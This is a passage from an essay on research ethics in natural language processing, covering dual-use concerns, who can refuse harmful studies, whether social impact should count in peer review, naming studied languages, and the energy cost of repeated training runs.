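| The claim exceeds the evidence | A weak predictor is offered to judges as a checker | Test it further or claim less |

A remedy for one objection may not address another. Removing surnames from the Chinese dataset would protect defendants, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that no algorithm should influence a sentence. Better accuracy wouldn't satisfy them either, because a perfect predictor of past sentences would reproduce any discrimination in them. Withholding the Zurich results may deter other researchers, but it doesn't undo the deception.

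Rejecting a whole paper because a claim exceeds the evidence is usually excessive. Reviewers can instead ask authors to state what their results don't show. For example, *The Law and NLP* (2023) reports that judgment prediction was the most common task in its review of legal NLP, and that such systems typically take the facts of a case from the court's opinion. A judge writes that opinion knowing the outcome and may stress the facts that support it, so a high score doesn't show that a program could predict the outcome beforehand.

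Critics of a task often object to its use rather than to research on it. A model that should never sentence anyone might still help reveal that courts punish one ethnic group more harshly. Valvoda and colleagues oppose automating judges partly because judges in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, make law as well as apply it. They don't want to ban research on judgments, but suggest more work on lawyers' arguments. Their point about making law applies less directly to China, where past decisions don't bind judges in the same way.

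People who fear misuse can also respond with measures short of refusal. Leins and colleagues describe how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 while looking for abuse, and found little. In virology, the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing research on how bird flu could spread between ferrets, and later granted the licence.

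### What researchers do about misuse

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed NLP researchers and practitioners about dual use, a term they limit to the malicious reuse of work that was not intended to cause harm. Most respondents (77%) considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, while 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

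Respondents most often feared that others would use their work for manipulation, oppression or surveillance. They rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 2.7 for searching and mining text to 4.3 for NLP applications. They tended to consider misuse more often while choosing an idea or writing the paper than after publication, when someone might be misusing the work.

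These percentages are rough because Kaffee and colleagues received 256 responses but only 48 complete ones, almost all from Europe and North America. Not all respondents were sympathetic (one wrote, "Please don't ruin science"), but people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey. The true share of researchers who do nothing may therefore be higher.

Kaffee and colleagues propose adding eight questions to conference checklists, such as whether a company or government could use the work for surveillance. The questions may prompt useful thought, but many language tools could serve surveillance, so a "yes" alone isn't a reason to stop. Their definition of dual use also excludes work whose main purpose is harmful, and their example is predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes. A reviewer who asked only about dual use could therefore miss the most serious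 objection to the prison-term paper.

### Who could say no

| Who decides | Power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Can drop or change an idea at once | Gains from going ahead |
| University board | Can act before a study begins | Often covers only direct dealings with people, and may only advise |
| Reviewers | Can refuse publication | See the study after participants have been harmed |
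| Funder | Can withhold money until researchers address the risks | Can't stop work that is cheap or paid for by someone else |
| Affected people | Can identify harms that outsiders miss, and refuse to take part | May disagree, be too numerous to ask, or want to avoid scrutiny |
| Law | Can bind everyone in a country | Is slow, blunt and limited by borders |

Several of these checks did not stop the Zurich experiment. The researchers believed the benefits justified the deception, and the committee could only advise them. Conference or journal reviewers would have seen the paper months after the last comment was posted. Contacting the moderators beforehand would probably have stopped the study or changed its design. Ungless and colleagues recommend such early contact so that people can object to a technology before anyone builds it.

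Contacting people early is much harder when the data describe hundreds of thousands of defendants. Not everyone affected by a study should have a veto either, because some of them hold power that researchers ought to examine. In 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use judges' identities to analyse or predict their decisions. The law protects judges from unfair profiling, but it also obstructs research into whether some of them are biased.

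Kaffee and colleagues describe a promising check by funders. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford University set up a panel that considers a proposal's effects on society before researchers receive a grant. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed thought the review had influenced their project's design. Such a panel can flag a project like the prison-term predictor, which a board concerned only with human subjects might never see. But Chen and several colleagues worked for a company, and a university's grant panel has no authority over companies.

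Conference reviewers are the most visible judges, but ACL admits that it is "sorely lacking" the people to do all the ethics reviewing it would like. Reviewers usually see a study after it has been run, so they are best placed to correct exaggerated claims and ask for safer releases. Someone who can act before the study starts needs to decide whether it may deceive people.

### The case against refusing

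Opponents of refusal argue that bad actors will go ahead anyway, so stopping careful researchers only leaves the public less informed. This is a good reason to study automated persuasion, since governments and platforms can't prepare for a danger that nobody has measured. It doesn't justify deceiving people without their consent, just as the existence of burglars doesn't entitle researchers to break into houses to test the locks. The argument is also weaker when the research would make a harmful system much cheaper or easier to build.

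Openness can also expose flaws. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) studied such systems partly to show that they were "far from practical use". Delphi's website embarrassed its makers, but Jiang and colleagues used 78,131 of the public's questions to train a better version. The rate at which the model denied people basic rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. A private company selling moral advice might have hidden the same faults. Still, the institute could have learned much of this from a smaller group of invited testers.

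Refusing to do research can also harm people. Valvoda and colleagues compare rejecting all legal NLP to denying patients a new medical treatment, because cheaper legal advice could help people who can't afford a lawyer. People who would have benefited from abandoned research rarely know it, so they are unlikely to complain to a conference.

Reviewers also bring different moral and legal traditions to an international conference. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras ask why a researcher in Singapore or Africa should have to follow Europe's unusually strict idea of privacy. They also warn against "moralism", by which they mean holding researchers to more than the law and minimal standards such as not harming others. Refusals based on one region's customs could easily shut out researchers from elsewhere.

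But disagreement about some standards doesn't rule out all of them, and Tsarapatsanis and Aletras themselves keep the rule against harm. A reviewer who wants to refuse a paper should be able to name the people at risk, explain how the study would hurt them, and say why changing the design, release or claims wouldn't be enough. The conference could then ask a second reviewer who knows the country where the research took place to check that explanation.

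## Should social impact count as part of experimental quality?

Most submissions to an NLP conference raise no question of refusal, but reviewers still have to judge the quality of each study. Researchers disagree about whether a study's likely effects on people should count towards that judgement.

Ulmer and colleagues offer a compromise in their 2022 guide to experimental standards. They list good practices for data, code, experiments and publication, and mark each one as either a minimum requirement or a further recommendation. They require authors to consider the ethical and social impact of their work, but only recommend writing an ethics statement and considering the environmental impact. They grant that such matters may not directly affect reproducibility, by which they mean that other people can confirm a finding from the information in the paper.

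Under the compromise, a harmful experiment can still be sound, but its authors should think about the harm. The compromise doesn't include a way to check that they did, and reviewers can't see what authors considered unless the authors write it down. The guide's own ethics statement is a single sentence saying that its authors foresee no immediate negative consequences, although the guide also warns that rigorous experiments can favour rich laboratories and raise environmental concerns. The guide also doesn't say what a reviewer should do after concluding that a sound study would hurt people.

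There are at least four answers to this question, and we can test them on an imagined submission. Suppose researchers submit a paper called "Detecting Depression in Natural Language". They trained a model on English forum posts by people who had said whether a doctor had diagnosed them with depression. The model is right 84.0% of the time, compared with an average of 83.2% for the best earlier system, but they trained it only once. They write in the introduction that the program could "help to fight depression at work", but they don't say who would run it or see the results.

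### Judging the result alone

Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of machine learning at the University of Washington, thinks conferences should judge technical papers on their science. When NeurIPS introduced ethics reviews in 2020, Domingos asked on Twitter how it would "guard against ideological biases in such reviews", as GeekWire reported.

Domingos makes a good point about general techniques in The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). He writes that a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on its social benefits and harms, although the algorithm might have thousands of uses its inventor knows nothing about. One could add that a result is no less true because somebody may misuse it. If reviewers lower a paper's score because they dislike its likely use, readers can't tell from the score whether the experiment was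 good.

Domingos also argues that learning algorithms can't be racist, any more than the formula *y* = *ax* + *b* can. This is less convincing. Domingos accepts that data can be biased, and in a trained model the data determine *a* and *b*. People use the trained model, so they get whatever bias it has learned.

A reviewer who followed Domingos would ask whether 84.0% is really better than 83.2%, an important question when the model was trained only once. But the reviewer would have no reason to ask who might read employees' messages, even though the paper proposes using the program at work.

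### Disclosure without a score

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It's Time to Do Something*, want reviewers to require authors to discuss the possible harms of their work as well as its benefits, a proposal they first made in 2018. They compare the usual computing paper to a medical article that praises a treatment and omits its side effects. Authors would have to support this discussion with evidence, and suggest policies or other technologies that could reduce the harms. As a starting rule, they would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

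However, Hecht and colleagues would still let a paper be published even if everyone expected it to do more harm than good. Instead, public funders could refuse to pay for such work, and universities could consider a record of antisocial projects when hiring or promoting people. The proposal is harsher than it first appears, because a researcher could lose a job over papers that conferences had accepted.

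The best argument for counting social impact is that authors already make predictions about society when they describe the good their work will do. If they claim a social benefit, reviewers can fairly ask for the evidence on the other side.

In the depression paper, they would ask who receives the predictions. An employee might welcome a private suggestion to see a doctor, but people could lose their jobs if a manager received a list of names. Suppose that 50 of a firm's 1,000 employees are depressed and that the program is right 84% of the time, both for employees with depression and for those without it. It would flag 42 people with depression and 152 without it. The authors could calculate this from their own results and a plausible rate of depression, without having to forecast wider effects on society.

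Many real papers are just as unclear about their users. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) examined 49 highly cited papers on hate speech to find what each proposed to build, what it was meant to achieve, and who would act on the output. Thirty-four presented a way to identify hateful text without making clear how people would use it or who would act on it. A paper could have several purposes, and of all the purposes recorded, 64% were vague and only about 15% were definite practical uses.

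A paper can have a clear purpose without having a practical use. Chamoun and colleagues count "we want to understand how sarcasm works" as a clear purpose, but not "we want to fight hate" if the paper doesn't connect that aim to the experiment. They had to interpret what authors meant, and the two annotators agreed only moderately well.

Chamoun and colleagues also built a language-model system to classify papers and applied it to 102 fact-checking papers from 2023 and 2024. Compared with an earlier sample, the share proposing fully automated fact-checking had fallen from 22% to 7.8%, while the share proposing to assist human fact-checkers had risen from 18% to 27.5%. Vague purposes had also become more common. The system makes mistakes, and they say it isn't precise enough to help decide which papers to accept.

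Giving points for social impact could make vague claims of benefit more common. Ousidhoum and colleagues found that papers on less-studied languages often promised benefits with weak support, and authors would have more reason to do this if promises raised their scores. Requiring disclosure without scoring the size of the benefit would reduce that temptation.

### When a social fact is also a scientific one

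Another problem with the depression paper is that its title refers to natural language, but the researchers tested only English. Emily Bender has argued since 2009 that this kind of claim is a scientific mistake, whatever its social effects.

As Bender explains in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, some researchers used to call their systems "language independent" because nobody had programmed rules of English into them. But if researchers keep adjusting systems to do better on English tests, the systems may come to depend on features of English. English has spaces between words, a fairly fixed word order and only a few forms of most words. It also has far more training text than most languages. A method that relies on any of these may fail in Thai, which doesn't put spaces between words, or in a language where one verb has hundreds of forms.

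In 2011 Bender advised researchers to name the language they study, even if it is English. Several colleagues independently began calling this the "Bender rule" in 2019, and its usual wording became "always name the language you're working on". Bender regards it as the bare minimum. Naming English shows readers that the evidence covers only English, though it doesn't make a system work in other languages.

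Many authors still don't follow the rule. Ducel and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, labelled nearly 1,000 articles by hand and used those labels to classify the rest automatically. They found that 30% to 40% of ACL articles didn't name the language studied, compared with 10% to 20% at LREC, the conference for language data. These rates changed little over time, apart from a possible improvement at ACL in 2020.

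The same reasoning applies to people. If all the forum posts came from young Americans, the researchers have no evidence about how well the program works for older people in Scotland. Ulmer and colleagues also treat this as a matter of evidence. They ask researchers to document whom a dataset represents and to limit their conclusions accordingly, and they do so in their advice on data rather than their advice on ethics statements.

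Reviewers have to apply this standard evenly. Barkhordar and colleagues count it as bias when a reviewer demands English results to validate a paper that makes claims only about another language, or says such a paper is better suited to a workshop. The depression team should either change its title to "Detecting Depression in English Forum Posts" or test other languages. A team that studied only Korean, and said so, would already meet the standard.

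This is the easiest of the four positions to defend, because even Domingos could accept it, but it is incomplete. Even if the researchers retitled the paper, tested the program on every age group and reported the results perfectly, an employer could still use the program to decide whom to dismiss.

### Rejecting sound work

ACL's ethics committee goes further, saying in the *ethical review recommendations* that having a separate committee should not discourage ordinary reviewers and chairs from rejecting papers over ethical concerns. It wants such concerns to become part of standard review. NeurIPS had taken a similar position in its 2020 call for papers, saying that it might reject work that created or reinforced unfair bias "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

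The best argument for counting social impact as part of experimental quality is that publishing a paper both certifies that a result is true and gives the work prestige and an audience. It often helps to spread the code too. Many medical journals won't publish a trial whose subjects didn't consent, however reliable the findings.

Suppose the reviewers ask the depression team who would see the predictions, and the team answers that managers would, without telling their staff. A reviewer could then reject the paper even if the gain in accuracy were real. That seems right if the team won't change the proposal, because the team itself would be recommending the harmful use and the reviewer wouldn't have to imagine a distant misuse.

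The position makes more sense as a limit on what a conference will publish, however accurate the system, than as a reason to subtract harm from a paper's score, because nobody can say how many points of accuracy would make up for one unfair dismissal.

ACL's procedures already allow separate scientific and ethical judgements. ACL Rolling Review tells ethics reviewers that they aren't writing a scientific review, and under ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* the ethics chairs send recommendations to the programme chairs. A paper can therefore be judged scientifically sound but ethically unacceptable, and its authors know which problem to fix. This arrangement seems best. Facts about whose language a study covers belong in the scientific score, because they determine what the evidence shows. Authors should disclose foreseeable harm, but that harm should affect acceptance only through a separate decision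 with stated reasons.

### Poor forecasts and untrained reviewers

Even disclosure assumes that researchers can foresee the effects of their work. But according to *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations*, many computer scientists tend to deal with consequences only in hindsight, even though they see the value of thinking ahead.

Hecht and colleagues reply that researchers can predict many uses if they try. They say it was obvious years ago that self-driving vehicles could severely disrupt the job market. The example also shows the limits of their reply, because it is much easier to predict that something could happen than when it will happen or how many people it will affect. Reviewers can reasonably expect authors to discuss the uses they propose and harms that have already occurred with similar systems, but they shouldn't expect a team with a faster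 algorithm to invent a scenario.

Reviewers may be no better at this than authors. Alikhani and Prabhakaran warn that needless flags can hold up valuable research. Experts are also hard to recruit. NeurIPS (2022) invited 328 people with experience in AI ethics to review papers that year, and only 128 agreed.

Training could help reviewers. The course that Nissim and colleagues first taught in Groningen, and later in Pavia and Turin, has students check the ethics statements of published papers against the Responsible NLP Checklist. Students also label the emotions in texts and discuss whether the task makes sense. This is good preparation for reviewing, though Nissim and colleagues don't test whether it leads to better decisions. The course takes at least 28 hours of teaching, so giving it to 10,000 reviewers would take at least 280,000 hours of their time.

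ACL's conferences are already short of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review says that 38% of the submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record, so many of the people adding to the workload may have little experience to bring to reviewing. It would be more practical to teach every reviewer to check that a paper's claims match its data, and leave difficult ethical cases to a smaller trained group.

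### Political conformity

Domingos's question about ideological bias started a bitter argument. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, replied that qualitative methods are rigorous too and that ethical assessment can be generalised. The leaders of Domingos's former department objected to his tone, including his use of the word "deranged", and to his dismissal of harm to marginalised groups. They also said that potential harm "does not necessarily negate the value of a given line of research", which is close to Hecht and colleagues' view. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that considering the ethical impact of AI research was "absolutely essential", but agreed with Domingos that online attacks were suppressing the free exchange of ideas.

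Later that month, Domingos joined the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Judea Pearl and others in signing *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020). They asked colleagues to judge scientific work on its merit and to keep debate free of prior restraint on topics or viewpoints. They argued that science often advances when people pursue ideas that others think implausible or wrong-headed, and that public shaming is especially harmful to students and junior researchers. The letter doesn't mention impact statements, so a person could support them and still sign it.

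The ethics reviews were small in scale. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), a pool of 22 reviewers assessed 13 papers that had received strong technical reviews, and NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds. It accepted 1,898 papers that year. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper for ethical reasons. These rejections were few, but even a few may lead other researchers to avoid a subject.

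Recent events in the United States give a better reason to worry about broad standards of social harm. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) describes how the State Department announced in May 2025 that it would exclude foreigners who studied misinformation, fact-checking or content moderation, and later threatened deportation as well. The department said it was protecting Americans' free speech, so it too was judging research by its supposed effects on society. A federal court blocked the policy in August 2026. In a representative survey in January 2026, 47% of researchers in the US said they had reframed their work because they feared negative consequences, and 36% had abandoned plans for at least one project.

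A reviewer who shared the State Department's view could reject a paper on detecting abusive posts because it would "harm free speech". Anyone who wants reviewers to weigh social harm should therefore ask how political opponents would use the same rule. A narrow rule is safer. It could require reviewers to say who would be hurt and how, and let the authors reply before the chairs decide. That wouldn't remove political bias, but it would make the bias easier to spot and challenge.

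### Five runs, five times the energy

New standards burden some researchers more than others. A university without an ethics board can't provide a letter of approval, and authors who write in a second language may find it harder to write the few careful paragraphs that would satisfy reviewers. Hecht and colleagues admit that some papers would bear an unfair share of the burden while standards developed, but they call that burden minimal compared with the benefits. They don't estimate either, and a rejection isn't a minimal burden for a student who has only one paper. Their suggestion that reviewers should be generous at first is more helpful.

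Repeating experiments can take far more resources than writing about impact. Training usually begins with random numbers, so a program can get different scores each time someone trains it. Ulmer and colleagues therefore list, as a minimum requirement, reporting the average over several runs and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs gives the *standard error*, which shows how uncertain the average is.

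Suppose the depression team trains its model four more times and gets 82.9%, 83.8%, 82.6% and 83.2%. The average of all five runs is 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points and a standard error of 0.59 / √5 = 0.26. Because the first run was lucky, the lead over the earlier system shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.1, which is well within the uncertainty.

If each run takes ten hours on eight processors that draw 400 watts each, it uses 32 kWh, and the four extra runs use 128 kWh. If five other teams had each used 32 kWh to build on the false result, they would have wasted 160 kWh, so the repetition was worth it.

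The calculation looks very different for a large language model. The table uses Patterson and colleagues' estimate of 1,287,000 kWh for training GPT-3 once:

| Number of runs | Depression model | Standard error of its average score | Model the size of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 kWh | 0.59 points | 1.3 million kWh |
| 5 | 160 kWh | 0.26 points | 6.4 million kWh |
| 20 | 640 kWh | 0.13 points | 25.7 million kWh |

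Halving the standard error takes four times as much energy. Ulmer and colleagues cite a much lower estimate for training GPT-3, 188,702 kWh, but even then five runs would use 943,510 kWh. They also cite a cost of about $12 million for one training run, which few universities could pay, and five runs would cost about $60 million.

Ulmer and colleagues' guide puts rigour ahead of saving energy, because it makes repeated runs a minimum requirement and computational efficiency only a recommendation. This priority makes sense for the depression model but not for GPT-3. They recognise the conflict and say the community must decide together whether the knowledge gained from large models justifies the energy they use.

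Part of the answer depends on what the researchers claim. If they say a training method is better, they need several training runs, because one good score could be luck. If they only describe a particular model that people will use, they can test that model thoroughly without training another. They can also estimate how much its score depends on the choice of test questions by resampling its saved answers, which takes almost no energy. To study the method, they can repeat the experiment with smaller models, although the result may not hold for larger ones. Reviewers should let a poor laboratory make a narrower claim instead of demanding runs it can't afford.

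### What researchers think

The broadest evidence about researchers' opinions comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who had published at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. Respondents gave their own views and guessed how many others shared them. The percentages exclude those who didn't take a side.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
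|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations can sometimes conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| It is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily misuse | 59% | 57% |
| Better data and accuracy could, in principle, solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |

Respondents were also divided on whether it is inherently unethical to build systems that predict psychological characteristics such as emotions, and 48% said it is. They would probably have disagreed about the depression paper too. Sixty percent thought the carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern for the field.

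The survey didn't ask whether reviewers should consider social impact, so these answers don't show which of the four positions respondents support. Someone who believes that ethics and science can conflict might conclude that reviewers should keep them apart. But the low support for the last statement in the table suggests that few researchers would think the Bender rule and better test data were enough. Most respondents (89%) thought that NLP's effect on the world had been good so far, but 67% agreed that most published NLP work was of dubious scientific value, so the field's social critics aren't the only people who want higher standards.

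The 327 respondents made up about 5% of those eligible. Americans were heavily over-represented, and many respondents had found the survey through Twitter. Opinions may have changed since ChatGPT appeared. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 155 researchers on a narrower subject, the use of language models by people paid to supply human data. It too warns that those most worried about the problem were more likely to answer.

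### Standards that companies can ignore

These rules apply only to people who submit work to conferences. A company can release a language model to millions of users with a report it wrote itself, and no reviewer can stop it. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most widely cited research of the next ten years, and 74% thought that private firms had too much influence over the field. If conferences make heavy demands, academics will have to meet them, while the companies with the most powerful systems will not have to change what they do.

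Conference standards still affect companies somewhat. Many company researchers publish at these conferences, and many students who learn the standards later work in industry. Companies also use academic benchmarks to advertise their models. If reviewers required each benchmark paper to state whose language the benchmark tests, buyers could see that a high score on an English test is little evidence of how well a model handles Yoruba. But a company can leave that detail out of its advertising.

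Hecht and colleagues suggest that technology journalists act like peer reviewers, asking companies about the harms of their products and finding other experts if a company mentions only benefits. Journalists can reach far more people than a conference can, but only governments can make a company answer. In the 2022 survey, just 41% of researchers agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of NLP systems.
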